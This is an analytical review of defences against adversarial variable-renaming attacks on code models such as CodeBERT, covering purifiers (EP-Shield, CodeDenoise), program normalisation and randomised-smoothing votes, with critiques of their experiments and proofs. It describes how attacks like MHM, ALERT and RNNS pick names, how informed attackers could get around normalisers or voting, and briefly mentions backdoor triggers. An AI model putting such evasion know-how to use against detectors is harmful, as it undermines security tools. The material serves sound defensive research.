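A purifier is meant to undo an attacker's renaming before the victim model classifies the program. It doesn't have to recover the original name, as long as the replacement doesn't cause the mistake. This could plausibly work on new attacks too, because a repair model is built to find names that don't fit the code, and a badly fitting name looks wrong whichever search method the attacker used to pick it.

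Mu and colleagues built a purifier, EP-Shield, from the output of four renaming attacks and tested it on a fifth, RNNS. On vulnerability detection, it repaired RNNS examples at least as often as examples from the other four attacks. Adversarial training did clearly worse on RNNS than on the attacks used in training. This is decent evidence that repair still works when an attack searches for names in a new way. But it doesn't show whether repair works against other kinds of edit, and some details of the experiment make even the narrower result hard to interpret.

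Other purifiers target backdoors, where an attacker plants a trigger in the training data and later uses it to force a wrong answer. *CodePurify* (2024) replaces a suspicious name with one suggested by a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words.

### How EP-Shield works

Mu and colleagues built EP-Shield in four steps.

1. They ran MHM, WIR-Random, ALERT and Beam-Attack against CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART on clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarisation. They kept only the successful attacks, which gave them over 50,000 adversarial examples.
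2. They showed GPT-4 each example beside its original and had it rate the new names from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (natural), with a short analysis. The prompt asks whether each name suits its role in the program and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it.
3. They had GPT-4 repair the examples. The repair prompt contains only the altered program and allows changes to identifiers and nothing else. They then ran the victim model on each repaired program and discarded those it still got wrong, which left about 46,000.
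4. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to reproduce GPT-4's ratings and repairs.

The training objectives are ordinary imitation of GPT-4:

```
scoring:  maximise E [ log P(analysis, score | instruction, original, altered) ]
repair:   maximise E [ log P(repaired program | instruction, original, altered) ]
```

P is the probability that the Qwen model assigns to GPT-4's answer. The victim model affects the repair training only through the filter in step 3. After training, EP-Shield repairs programs without using the victim model.

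One reason not to use GPT-4 is its cost. On clone detection, ALERT needs over 2,000 queries per program, at about 300 tokens each. Mu and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 would cost about $18 for each program attacked. This assumes that all of the attacker's queries pass through the defence, which did not happen in their experiments.

One of their examples is a Java function that turns four bytes into a floating-point number. These are its opening lines before the attack, after the attack and after the repair:

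```java
public static float float4(int a, int b, int c, int d)

public static float f256(int a, int b, int c, int j)

public static float calculateFloat(int byte1, int byte2, int byte3, int byte4)
```

The attack changed two names, and the summary became "Calculate the F256 value of two bits", with a BLEU score of zero. After the repair it was "Calculate a float from four bytes", which scored 27.16, slightly better than the 25.28 for the original code. EP-Shield did not recover the original names, and it also renamed variables that the attacker had left alone, such as `mant`, which became `mantissa`. The repair therefore moves the whole program towards conventional naming. This does no harm here but is a worry for authorship attribution, where EP-Shield did much worse.

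### Scores and false alarms

GPT-4 gave most adversarial examples a score of 1 or 2. The ranges below cover the nine combinations of victim model and task.

| Attack | Share scoring 2 or less | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| MHM | 97.5% to 99.9% | 1.16 |
| WIR-Random | 97.1% to 99.7% | 1.18 |
| ALERT | 70.1% to 96.0% | 1.94 |
| Beam-Attack | 53.1% to 90.2% | 2.33 |

ALERT and Beam-Attack choose names that fit the context, and it shows. On summarisation with PLBART, 47% of Beam-Attack's examples scored above 2.

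Six programmers also rated the test examples. EP-Shield's score matched theirs exactly 65% of the time and was within one point 95% of the time. Agreement was much higher for MHM (86%) than for Beam-Attack (50%). The MHM figure is unsurprising because nearly all of its examples deserve a 1, so always answering 1 would do about as well. Mu and colleagues also cite Mann-Whitney tests with p below 0.05 as a sign of agreement, but a small p in that test indicates the two sets of scores differ.

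To measure false alarms, they had EP-Shield score 1,000 clean programs from each task's training set.

| Flag programs that score | Clone detection | Summarisation | Vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44% | 2.23% | 0.58% |
| 2 or less | 6.07% | 9.47% | 3.91% |
| 3 or less | 15.44% | 16.76% | 7.29% |
| 4 or less | 64.30% | 60.52% | 62.27% |

The recommended threshold of 2 flags 3.91% to 9.47% of clean code. Whether that is low depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 programs are adversarial and the detector flags 9 of them. At the false-positive rate for clone detection, it would also flag about 60 of the 990 clean programs, so almost nine in ten alarms would be false.

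A false alarm only causes some renaming, and the victim model may well still answer correctly, but Mu and colleagues don't report how often it does. Results from a related setting suggest that repair could do considerable damage. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had language models translate obfuscated programs into Python, either directly or after first restoring the code themselves. With GPT-4.1, restoring the code first fixed 69.8% of the translations that failed because of obfuscation but broke 8.4% of those that were correct despite it. With CodeLlama-7B, it fixed 32.2% and broke 33.5%.

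If repair fixes a share R of the broken cases and breaks a share D of the working ones, then repairing everything fixes more cases than it breaks only when more than D/(R + D) of the cases are broken. That threshold is about 11% for GPT-4.1 and about 51% for CodeLlama-7B. These models had no special training in repair, so EP-Shield may do better. Still, where attacks are likely to be rare, a defence needs a very low D or a good way of choosing what to repair.

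EP-Shield's defence success rates also seem to have been measured by sending every adversarial example straight to the repair step. In deployment, the scoring step would come first and miss some of them. Against Beam-Attack on summarisation with PLBART, for example, EP-Shield repairs 89.12%. If it repaired only the 53.1% of examples that score 2 or less, it would fix roughly 47% of the total (53.1% of 89.12%).

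Scoring code and repairing it are different skills, so a good result on one doesn't show that a model is good at the other. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for language models that undo obfuscation. Across 175,864 code methods, the best set-up for spotting obfuscated names was not the best for recovering meaningful names.

### Results on the four training attacks

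The table gives defence success rates, averaged over the four attacks.

| Task and victim | EP-Shield | GPT-4 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 98.81% | 96.73% | 89.32% |
| Clone detection, CodeGPT | 98.22% | 97.58% | 20.82% |
| Clone detection, PLBART | 98.64% | 99.02% | 89.77% |
| Vulnerability detection, CodeBERT | 95.93% | 98.23% | 92.22% |
| Vulnerability detection, CodeGPT | 93.39% | 95.78% | 88.45% |
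| Vulnerability detection, PLBART | 87.24% | 86.06% | 87.51% |
| Summarisation, CodeBERT | 91.08% | 92.02% | 74.74% |
| Summarisation, CodeGPT | 89.00% | 89.76% | 65.86% |
| Summarisation, PLBART | 89.70% | 91.01% | 80.22% |

EP-Shield beats adversarial training in eight of the nine rows, usually by a wide margin. Something probably went wrong in training to produce the 20.82% for CodeGPT on clone detection, because adversarially trained CodeGPT models scored about 70% or more on the same task in Duan and colleagues' experiments.

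The comparison with GPT-4 favours EP-Shield. Mu and colleagues trained the repair model on half of the 46,000 filtered repairs and tested it on the other half, so the test set contained only programs that GPT-4 had already repaired successfully. GPT-4's own figures seem to include its failures, and the published percentages support this. For ALERT's attacks on PLBART in vulnerability detection, the percentages fit a total of 945 examples, of which GPT-4 repaired 773 (81.80%). EP-Shield's 87.08% fits 337 out of 387, and 387 is half of 773, rounded up. If EP-Shield also failed on the examples that GPT-4 couldn't repair, its success rate across all such examples would be about 71%.

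The filter hardly affects the CodeBERT results, because GPT-4 failed on only about 3 of 222 ALERT examples and 1 of 64 from Beam-Attack. But some of the tests were small. EP-Shield's 93.75% against Beam-Attack is probably 30 out of 32, and it counts for a quarter of the 95.93% average in the table.

### RNNS as the unseen attack

Mu and colleagues then tested both defences on RNNS examples, using vulnerability detection on the OWASP Benchmark.

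| Victim and defence | Mean of four training attacks | RNNS | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, EP-Shield | 95.93% | 99.50% | +3.57 |
| CodeBERT, adversarial training | 92.22% | 73.02% | −19.20 |
| CodeGPT, EP-Shield | 93.39% | 97.34% | +3.95 |
| CodeGPT, adversarial training | 88.45% | 66.00% | −22.45 |
| PLBART, EP-Shield | 87.24% | 87.32% | +0.08 |
| PLBART, adversarial training | 87.51% | 82.35% | −5.16 |

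With adversarial training, accuracy fell on all three victim models, which fits the earlier evidence that this defence protects best against the search it trained on. On CodeGPT it fell to 66.00%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With EP-Shield, accuracy did not fall on any of the three. PLBART is the fairest comparison because the two defences were equally accurate there on the training attacks, and EP-Shield was five points more accurate on RNNS.

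That supports the claim that a repair model trained on names from four searches can also fix names from a fifth, and that it depends less on the particular search than a retrained victim model does.

EP-Shield probably scores higher on the unseen attack, RNNS, because RNNS examples are easier to repair, not because it handles unseen attacks better than familiar ones. Unlike ALERT and Beam-Attack, RNNS doesn't check whether a name suits the surrounding code, so its names should be easier to spot. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the attack succeeds by renaming a single variable from `b` to `h`.

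RNNS also tends to change less of the program. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, successful RNNS attacks replaced about 3.6 variables on average across six datasets, compared with 5.2 to 5.6 for MHM and 5.7 to 6.3 for ALERT. The remaining original names may help a repair model work out what the altered ones should be. This can't be the full explanation, since MHM replaced about as few variables as RNNS on Devign, the vulnerability dataset. GPT-4's naturalness scores for the RNNS examples would help settle the question, but Mu and colleagues don't report any.

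They also don't say how many RNNS examples they used. The 99.50% requires at least 199 examples, but PLBART's 87.32% could come from as few as 71. With so few, chance alone could move it by several points.

The more serious limit is that RNNS, too, only renames identifiers. EP-Shield's repair prompt forbids any change except renaming, so it can't undo structural edits. Better names might still restore the right answer when an attack such as CODA combines structural edits with renaming, but Mu and colleagues did not test this.

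All of the RNNS examples came from attacks on the victim model alone, without the repair step. Results can be very different when the attack targets the defended model. When Zhang and colleagues ran RNNS against a CodeBERT model that Yang and colleagues had adversarially trained on Devign, the attack succeeded on 95.37% of programs, compared with 69.18% for the undefended model. On clone detection, however, adversarial training reduced the success rate from 46.50% to 12.90%.

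### Were the programs new as well?

A new attack can alter programs that the repair model has already seen. With four attacks and three victim models, the data can contain up to twelve versions of one program, each with different names. The attack success rates that Mu and colleagues report imply an average of about two adversarial versions per program for vulnerability detection, three for clone detection and seven for summarisation.

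The EP-Shield paper splits the examples in half and does not mention keeping versions of the same program together. If the split was random, a test example from a program with seven versions has a 98% chance of having at least one of the other six in the training half. The chance is 75% with three versions and 50% with two. EP-Shield may therefore have been trained on GPT-4's repair of the same function it is tested on, and could partly be reproducing good names it memorised instead of inferring them.

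This could affect the RNNS result too. If the RNNS examples came from the same OWASP programs as the training data, EP-Shield had already seen many of the programs in training, even though the attack was new. Adversarial training may have had a similar advantage, so the comparison between the two defences is less affected than EP-Shield's absolute scores. A cleaner experiment would set aside a group of programs before running any attack and use only those for the RNNS test.

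It is also unclear whether EP-Shield sees the original code during training. In the formula for its repair objective, it receives both the original program and the altered one. A defender never has the original, and a model that can see it could copy the old names back. However, the formula may be inaccurate, because the prompt that produced GPT-4's repairs contains only the altered program, and names such as `calculateFloat` don't look like copies.

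The scoring prompt does include the original program, and Mu and colleagues note that a defender would have to change the prompt. With both versions, EP-Shield can identify exactly which names changed and only has to rate how odd they are. Its 65% agreement with human raters may therefore overstate how well it would score a program without the original.

### How much does the fine-tuning contribute?

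Qwen could already repair much of the code before Mu and colleagues fine-tuned it. On what appear to be the clone-detection examples, the untuned model's success rate ranged from 64.47% (MHM against CodeBERT) to 80.51% (ALERT against CodeBERT). Fine-tuning raised every rate above 95%. The largest gains, 28 to 34 percentage points, were on MHM's examples, which have the strangest names.

Fine-tuning therefore helps against the attacks in its training data. Its contribution against RNNS is unknown, because there are no RNNS results for the untuned model or GPT-4. If the untuned Qwen repaired 95% of the RNNS examples, EP-Shield's success would come mostly from what any code model has learned about sensible names, and little from the four training attacks. That would still be useful to a defender, but if the untuned model repaired only 70%, the result would also show that training on four attacks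 helps against a fifth.

The evaluation also lacks a simpler control in which the variables are renamed at random. An adversarial example depends on particular names, and in a task with two classes, any change that flips the victim model's wrong answer makes it right. Some of the repairs may therefore work only because they change the names the attacker chose.

### CodeDenoise, a repair model that trains on no attacks

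*On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes CodeDenoise, a purifier meant for ordinary mistakes. (Tian and Chen also worked on the CODA attack.) A variable's name can mislead a model even when nobody intends it to. In the paper's example, CodeBERT labels a bubble sort as a selection sort because of a variable called `a1_selection`, and renaming it `count` corrects the answer.

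CodeDenoise processes each program in three stages.

1. It makes as many copies of the program as there are identifiers and renames one randomly chosen identifier in each copy. If the victim's majority answer on the copies differs from its answer on the original, CodeDenoise treats the original answer as suspect. Otherwise it leaves the program alone.
2. It ranks the identifiers by how much attention the victim pays to them. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that determine how strongly each piece of text affects the others. CodeDenoise averages them over all layers and gives each identifier the highest value among its occurrences.
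3. It hides the top-ranked identifier and has a version of CodeBERT propose a new name. If the victim's answer changes, CodeDenoise stops and returns the new answer. If the answer stays the same but the victim becomes less confident in it, CodeDenoise keeps the new name and moves on to the next identifier.

CodeDenoise trains the CodeBERT that proposes names only on programs the victim model classifies correctly, so that it learns names this victim handles well. Unlike EP-Shield, CodeDenoise therefore needs a new name model for each victim, and it also needs access to the victim's attention weights.

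No attack was used to build CodeDenoise, so every attack is unseen. Tian and colleagues ran a small test with the ALERT attack on four-class defect prediction, using CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 as victim models. CodeDenoise flagged 90.59% of the adversarial examples and "successfully denoises 56.17% of them". If "them" means the flagged examples, the overall defence success rate is about 51%.

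EP-Shield repaired 87% to 97% of ALERT's examples on vulnerability detection, but ALERT was one of the attacks it was trained on, and the dataset and two of the three victim models were different. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much training on attacks helps. Repair is also harder for CodeDenoise with four classes, because it accepts the first new answer it gets, which may also be wrong.

The high detection rate makes sense because an attack like ALERT stops as soon as the victim model's answer changes. The altered program is then only just across the decision boundary, and one more random renaming often restores the original answer. An attacker could continue until the wrong answer survived further renaming, which would probably make the example harder to flag.

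Ordinary mistakes are much harder to correct. Across 18 victim models, CodeDenoise corrected 21.91% of them and made 0.09% of the correct answers wrong. It took about half a second per program. It corrected 10.84% of the mistakes when the replacement names were random and 15.50% when an ordinary CodeBERT suggested them. A random new name in the right place therefore gave about half of the benefit, which is why the missing random-renaming control matters for EP-Shield.

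Tian and colleagues also measured what happens when CodeDenoise skips the check and tries to repair everything. On defect prediction, this made 13.32% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 0.28% with the check. The victim models are wrong about 16% of the time on this task. Repairing everything would correct around 41% of those errors, raising accuracy by 6.5 points, but the newly wrong answers would lower it by about 11 points. With the check, the repairs gain only about 3.4 points but lose just 0.2.

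*On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) suggests that this kind of check is hard to build for ordinary mistakes. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested whether standard measures of a model's uncertainty can separate its wrong answers from its right ones. For vulnerability detection, the four measures they report scored between 0.56 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the input still raised CodeBERT's accuracy from 63.36% to 71.52% and GraphCodeBERT's from 62.99% to 65.26%, but it took 50 to 59 seconds per program. Rathnasuriya and Yang did not try their method on adversarial examples.

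## Can a defence work without learning from any attack?

Adversarial training and EP-Shield both learn from adversarial examples, so each may depend on the attacks that produced them. A defender can instead choose a set of edits and try to keep the model's answer the same under all of them. This requires no adversarial examples and, if it succeeds, works however an attacker searches among those edits.

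Two defences don't learn from any attack. Normalize-and-Predict rewrites each program in a standard form, and ENBECOME takes a majority vote of the predictions for randomly altered copies. Both did well in their developers' tests. But someone still has to choose the edits in advance, and Normalize-and-Predict lost a good deal of accuracy when attackers used seven edits that its rules didn't cover. ENBECOME has a mathematical guarantee against a limited amount of renaming, but the proof doesn't match the procedure its developers ran.

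### One standard form for equivalent programs

*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020; not the MARVEL team) describes an attacker by a relation R, a set of pairs of programs. The pair (x, z) belongs to R if the attacker can turn x into z with one edit. The attacker can make any number of edits in a row, and S(x) is the set of all programs they can reach from x.

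R can be drawn as a graph with a point for every possible program and an arrow from x to z for each pair (x, z) in R. If we ignore the direction of the arrows, the graph splits into connected components, which are groups of linked programs with no arrows between groups. The defender picks one program in each component as its normal form. A normaliser, N, then replaces every program with the normal form of its component. The model receives only normal forms, both in training and in use, so its answer to x is f(N(x)).

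Suppose an attacker turns x into x′ using edits in R. Each edit follows an arrow, so x′ is in the same component as x and N(x′) = N(x). The model therefore receives the same text for both and gives the same answer. This holds for any search method and any number of edits, even if the attacker knows every weight in the network.

Conversely, a classifier whose answer no edit in R can change must give a single answer for each component, whether or not it uses a normaliser. If it gave two different answers within a component, a single edit in R would turn some program there into one that gets a different answer.

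### What the standard form costs

The model can no longer use any difference between programs in the same component. Wang and colleagues give the best accuracy it can still reach:

```
sum over components C of [ max over labels l of  ( sum over x in C of  μ(x) η(x, l) ) ]
```

Here μ(x) is how often program x occurs, and η(x, l) is the probability that its correct label is l. The model does best by giving each component its most common label.

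Suppose Ann and Bob each write half of the programs, and their programs differ only in their loops. Ann uses `for` loops 80% of the time and Bob uses `while` loops 80% of the time. A classifier that guesses the author from the loops is right 80% of the time. If R includes swapping one kind of loop for the other, the two components merge and the best possible accuracy falls to 50%. If Ann were the more likely author of both kinds of program, merging them would not reduce the best possible accuracy.

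However, an attacker who can swap loops can reduce the first classifier's accuracy from 80% to zero, whereas a classifier that always answers "Ann" is still right half the time under attack. Normalisation therefore only removes accuracy that an attacker could have removed anyway. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If attackers can undo every edit in R with further edits in R, normalisation doesn't lower the best robust accuracy that any classifier could reach.

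One-way edits are more of a problem. In one example, a rare program x, which makes up 2% of the data, can become either z₁ or z₂, which make up 49% each. If all three have different labels, giving them a single normal form limits accuracy to 49%. A classifier that misclassifies x but distinguishes z₁ from z₂ reaches 98%, even under attack.

In a later version of the same work, *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (2022), Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues therefore give two programs the same normal form only if an attacker can turn each into the other. They use adversarial training for one-way edits and test this combination on malware detection. The detector's input is a list of the Windows functions a program calls, out of 22,761. An attacker can replace a call with an equivalent one or add useless calls. Adding calls is a one-way edit that can make any two lists identical, so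 the original rule would have given every program the same normal form.

The combined defence normalises nearly 2,000 groups of interchangeable calls and trains the detector against attacks that add calls. Under attack, the share of malware it missed rose from 5.0% to 5.5%. With adversarial training alone, the share rose from 5.8% to 27.9%. The undefended detector missed all the malware under attack. The combined defence raised false alarms on 11.9% of harmless programs, compared with 10.0% for the undefended detector.

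### A practical normaliser for source code

Finding a program's exact normal form could mean listing every equivalent program, and the number of these can grow exponentially with the number of edits. Wang and colleagues instead wrote FastNorm, which gives each program a score and applies only edits that lower it. The score is the sum of 16 counts, such as the number of `for` loops, C-style input and output calls, and unused variables and functions. Each edit lowers the score by at least one, and the score can't go below zero, so FastNorm always stops.

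The fragments below are adapted from one of their examples. The first is the original, the second is an attacker's version, and the third is the normal form of both under FastNorm's rules.

```cpp
for (i = k; i > 0; i--) printf("%d", ans[i]);
bool a = 0;

i = k;
while (i > 0) { cout << ans[i]; i--; }
bool a = false;

i = k;
while (i > 0) { cout << ans[i]; i--; }
bool a = 0;
```

FastNorm covers 35 of the 42 edits in an attack by Quiring and colleagues, which searches for sequences of edits that hide a program's author. Wang and colleagues left function inlining out of FastNorm. Inlining moves a function's body to the places that call it, but other files in a large project may still need the function. They also left out renaming that imitates another author's habits, because removing names would hide much of the evidence about the real author and an attacker may know the imitated author's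 style better than the defender does.

FastNorm therefore offers no protection against MHM, ALERT or RNNS, which only rename variables. Numbering them as well would stop all three attacks, but the model would lose whatever it had learned from names.

FastNorm can also miss edits it is supposed to cover. It takes any step that lowers the score and can get stuck before it reaches the true normal form. Two equivalent programs may then end up as different texts, in which case the proof no longer applies to them.

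### Tests on two authorship models

Wang and colleagues used 1,632 C++ files from Google Code Jam, where 204 programmers had each solved the same eight problems. Their models were a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step. They trained each model on seven problems, tested it on the eighth and averaged the results over all eight choices of test problem.

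The table combines both versions of the paper and gives the share of test files that each model attributed to the right author. In an informed search, the attacker runs each candidate program through the normaliser before querying the model. This makes no difference for models without a normaliser, so their scores barely change under informed search.

| Attack | Forest, normalised | LSTM, normalised | LSTM, adversarial training | Forest, no defence | LSTM, no defence |
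|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| 35 covered edits | 72.3% | 73.7% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 21.1% |
| 35 covered edits, informed search | 70.5% | 71.2% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 21.1% |
| All 42 edits | 70.2% | 71.5% | 25.1% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| All 42 edits, informed search | 37.3% | 49.9% | 25.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The 2020 paper's main claims come from the results for all 42 edits. The normalised LSTM was right on 71.5% of files, 70.6 points more than the undefended LSTM and 46.4 points more than the adversarially trained one. Normalisation raised the forest's accuracy by 69.4 points.

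Those gains probably depend on an attacker who ignores the normaliser. An informed search over the same 42 edits reduced the LSTM to 49.9% and the forest to 37.3%. The 2020 paper reports the same two figures for an attack that starts from the normal form and uses only the seven uncovered edits. If its search over all 42 edits had accounted for the normaliser, it should have found those seven and done at least as much damage.

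Against the informed search, the normalised LSTM still beats the undefended one by 49 points and the adversarially trained one by about 25. The forest leads the adversarially trained LSTM by about 12 points, but this lead is less certain because its results varied widely (37.3% ± 13.3).

A perfect normaliser would have kept accuracy as high under the covered edits as it was without an attack. With FastNorm, the informed search lowered accuracy by 5.6 points for the forest and 7.5 for the LSTM. FastNorm therefore does not fully normalise the edits it covers, but this reduces accuracy far less than the seven edits it leaves out.

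Adversarial training might have done better with more computing time. A full version was too slow, so Wang and colleagues limited the training attack to sequences of 5 edits instead of 25 and to 10 trial runs at each point in the search instead of 50. The resulting model was about 60% accurate against this weaker attack but only 25.1% accurate against the full one. Even this reduced training took over 20 days on a 72-core machine, whereas normalising all the data took less than 12 hours. They also prove that finding the attacker's most damaging program is PSPACE-hard in general, so there is probably no fast way to do adversarial training exactly.

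Normalisation lowered accuracy on unaltered files by 9.7 points for the LSTM and 14.3 for the forest. If every attacker used the informed search with all 42 edits, the gain from normalisation would outweigh this loss only if more than about 17% of files came from attackers for the LSTM, or about 28% for the forest. Many users would probably see far fewer attacks than that, though a forensic team examining malware might see more.

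The tests support the theory's claim that normalisation works whichever search method an attack uses, as long as the rules cover its edits. They don't include unfamiliar edits, because Wang and colleagues wrote the 35 rules from the list of edits this attack uses.

### A vote over altered copies

Randomised smoothing needs no list of rules for undoing edits. It was first used on images, adding different random noise to each copy of a picture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight guarantee for this method that holds for any network. Tian and colleagues adapted the method to code in CodeDenoise, which uses it to pick out suspect answers.

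*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents ENBECOME, a defence that needs no training and no access to the model's weights. For each incoming program, it makes 100 copies and randomly selects about 90% of the identifiers in each one. It then inserts, replaces or deletes random characters in the selected names, so that `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`. Every occurrence of a name changes in the same way. The victim model classifies all the copies, and ENBECOME returns the most common answer.

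It also reports a certified radius, r, for each program, which is the number of identifiers an attacker can supposedly rename in any way without changing the result of the vote.

### Where the guarantee comes from

The argument goes back to *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019). Its image classifier labels many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. Each copy keeps k randomly chosen pixels and replaces the rest with a blank symbol. Suppose an attacker has changed r pixels. A copy in which all r are blank is identical to a copy of the original picture with the same pixels blanked out, so it gets the same label. Only copies that still show a changed pixel can get a different one.

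Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted this to text by masking words, and *RobustMask* (2025) applies masking to models that rank documents. Han and colleagues carry the argument over to identifiers. If a program has h identifiers, each copy leaves k of them unaltered and the attacker renames r, then the chance that a copy keeps at least one of the attacker's names is

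```
β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)
```

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k identifiers out of h. ENBECOME certifies the largest r for which

```
lower bound − β × upper bound > 0.5
```

ENBECOME uses the 100 votes to estimate the bounds on the share of all possible copies that the model would classify correctly, allowing a 0.1% chance of error for each bound.

Suppose a program has seven identifiers, each copy changes six and leaves one unchanged (so h = 7 and k = 1), and all 100 votes are correct. The lower bound is the share p at which 100 correct votes in a row would have a probability of 0.001. Solving p¹⁰⁰ = 0.001 gives p = 0.933. The upper bound is almost exactly 1, and β is r/7.

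| Identifiers renamed, r | β | 0.933 − β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.790 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.505 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.362 |

The last value above 0.5 is at r = 3, so the certificate covers any renaming of up to three identifiers. (Han and colleagues describe k as the number of altered identifiers in one place and as the number kept in another. Only the second can be right, because k = 6 would give this program a radius of zero.)

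As long as each copy keeps at least one name, β is at least r/h, so the certificate can never cover half of a program's identifiers, even with a perfect vote. With 100 copies, the limit is about 43%. Han and colleagues report an average radius of 1.63 for vulnerability detection, where programs average 6.55 identifiers, and 2.39 for clone detection, where they average 8.20. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a radius of 1.85 for what appears to be the same vulnerability detector.

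Attackers often rename more than that. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of RNNS, MHM and ALERT, successful attacks replaced an average of between 3.6 and 6.3 variables. The datasets are not all the same, but many of these attacks would probably fall outside a certified radius of about two. The certificate also doesn't cover structural edits such as CODA's.

### Results against actual attacks

ENBECOME performed much better in tests than one would expect from its radii. Han and colleagues compared it with SPACE and with RoPGen, a defence that retrains the model on code in altered styles. The table gives attack success rates against CodeBERT. Han and colleagues call its first task defect detection.

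| Task and attack | No defence | RoPGen | SPACE | ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection, MHM | 36.12% | 20.50% | 23.40% | 8.80% |
| Vulnerability detection, ALERT | 46.80% | 21.47% | 29.85% | 8.74% |
| Vulnerability detection, CODA | 44.39% | 23.34% | 28.64% | 11.70% |
| Vulnerability detection, average | 42.43% | 21.77% | 27.29% | 9.74% |
| Clone detection, MHM | 8.71% | 2.19% | 5.76% | 0.95% |
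| Clone detection, ALERT | 17.73% | 3.92% | 10.64% | 1.36% |
| Clone detection, CODA | 38.10% | 10.51% | 21.03% | 1.68% |
| Clone detection, average | 21.51% | 5.54% | 12.47% | 1.33% |

The paper gives RoPGen's clone-detection average as 3.52%, but the mean of its three rates is 5.54%. ENBECOME still has the lowest rate in every row. It does well even against CODA, presumably because that attack succeeds mostly by renaming. Accuracy on unaltered programs hardly changed. The abstract reports a drop of 0.29% for vulnerability detection, but the detailed results show a rise from 61.86% to 62.15%.

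The amount of scrambling mattered little. In a separate test with ALERT on 1,000 vulnerability-detection samples, altering about 30% of the characters in the selected names cut the attack's success rate from 47.0% to 10.2%, and altering them at the highest rate cut it to 9.1%. Raising the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 made no difference.

ENBECOME also lowered attack success rates on other models and datasets. On vulnerability detection, it cut ALERT's success rate from 79.11% to 25.46% for GraphCodeBERT and from 77.88% to 13.32% for CodeT5. On OJ, where the model identifies which problem a program solves, the attack success rate fell from 32.10% to 1.93%. On CodeChef, where the model predicts whether a program will run correctly, it fell from 81.53% to 17.12%, but accuracy on unaltered code dropped by 4.26 points.

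The vote weakened BadCode, a backdoor attack, more on clone detection than on vulnerability detection. It reduced the attack's success rate from over 96% to 9.30% on clone detection, but only from 91.55% to 42.31% on vulnerability detection.

Classifying the copies for the vote takes 0.72 seconds per program in vulnerability detection, compared with 0.015 seconds for SPACE. Han and colleagues count the 1,328 seconds needed to create copies of 1,000 test programs as preparation, but ENBECOME also has to copy every new program, which adds about 1.3 seconds per program.

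They measured success rates on a fixed set of adversarial examples and don't mention rerunning the attacks against the vote. Such examples are fragile, as the CodeDenoise results suggested, and misspelling a few names can restore the right answer. An attacker who queried the vote directly could keep changing the code until most of the copies gave the wrong answer.

Zeng and colleagues did run attacks against their masked text classifier, and the gains were smaller. On news articles, the defence cut the success rate of one word-replacement attack from 83.2% to 39.6%, and of another from 71.8% to 53.9%. When they averaged the model's raw scores over the masked copies instead of counting votes, the two attacks succeeded 52.1% and 66.1% of the time. Votes hide small changes in confidence, so part of the protection came from making it harder for the attacker to search for changes that work. The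 same may be true of MARVEL's noise and of ENBECOME, which also counts votes.

### Does the guarantee hold?

The proof works only if the attacker's names are completely removed from some of the copies. Levine and Feizi use a blank symbol for this, and Zeng and colleagues use a fixed mask. Han and colleagues also treat the altered names as masked in their proof, but the procedure they describe only edits the characters, so traces of the attacker's name can remain.

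In the paper's opening example, an attack renames `inverse` to `CPUArchState`. At an alteration rate of 30%, ENBECOME makes about two edits to `inverse` or about four to `CPUArchState`. The names are at least ten single-character edits apart, so every copy of the attacked program differs from every copy of the original, even when ENBECOME has altered the attacker's name. The model may classify the copies differently, and the proof doesn't rule out that a single renaming changes all 100 votes.

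The radii of 1.63 and 2.39 are therefore not guarantees. They don't apply to a masked version of ENBECOME either, because Han and colleagues counted the votes on scrambled names, and the votes might have been different on masked ones. The measured success rates don't depend on the proof, so they are unaffected.

Replacing the selected names in a way that doesn't depend on the originals would fix this part of the proof. Numbered placeholders such as `v1` and `v2` would work, as would random names from a fixed list if duplicates are avoided. But a model that has never trained on such code might do worse on it. Levine and Feizi trained their classifiers on masked inputs, as did Zeng and colleagues, but ENBECOME is meant to avoid such training.

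Masking can also reduce accuracy, depending on how widely the evidence is spread through the text. When Zeng and colleagues masked 90% of the words in news articles, their model still classified 91.1% of the articles by topic correctly, and they could certify more than half of the articles against any change to five words. On film reviews, where one or two words may express the whole opinion, accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words masked to 49.6% with 90% masked. Vulnerability detection may be more like the reviews if a model relies on a few telling names.

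Another error would remain even with proper masking. ENBECOME multiplies β by the upper bound, which is valid only if keeping one of the attacker's names is independent of whether the model would have classified that copy of the original correctly. The two are not independent, because attackers choose the names that matter most to the classification.

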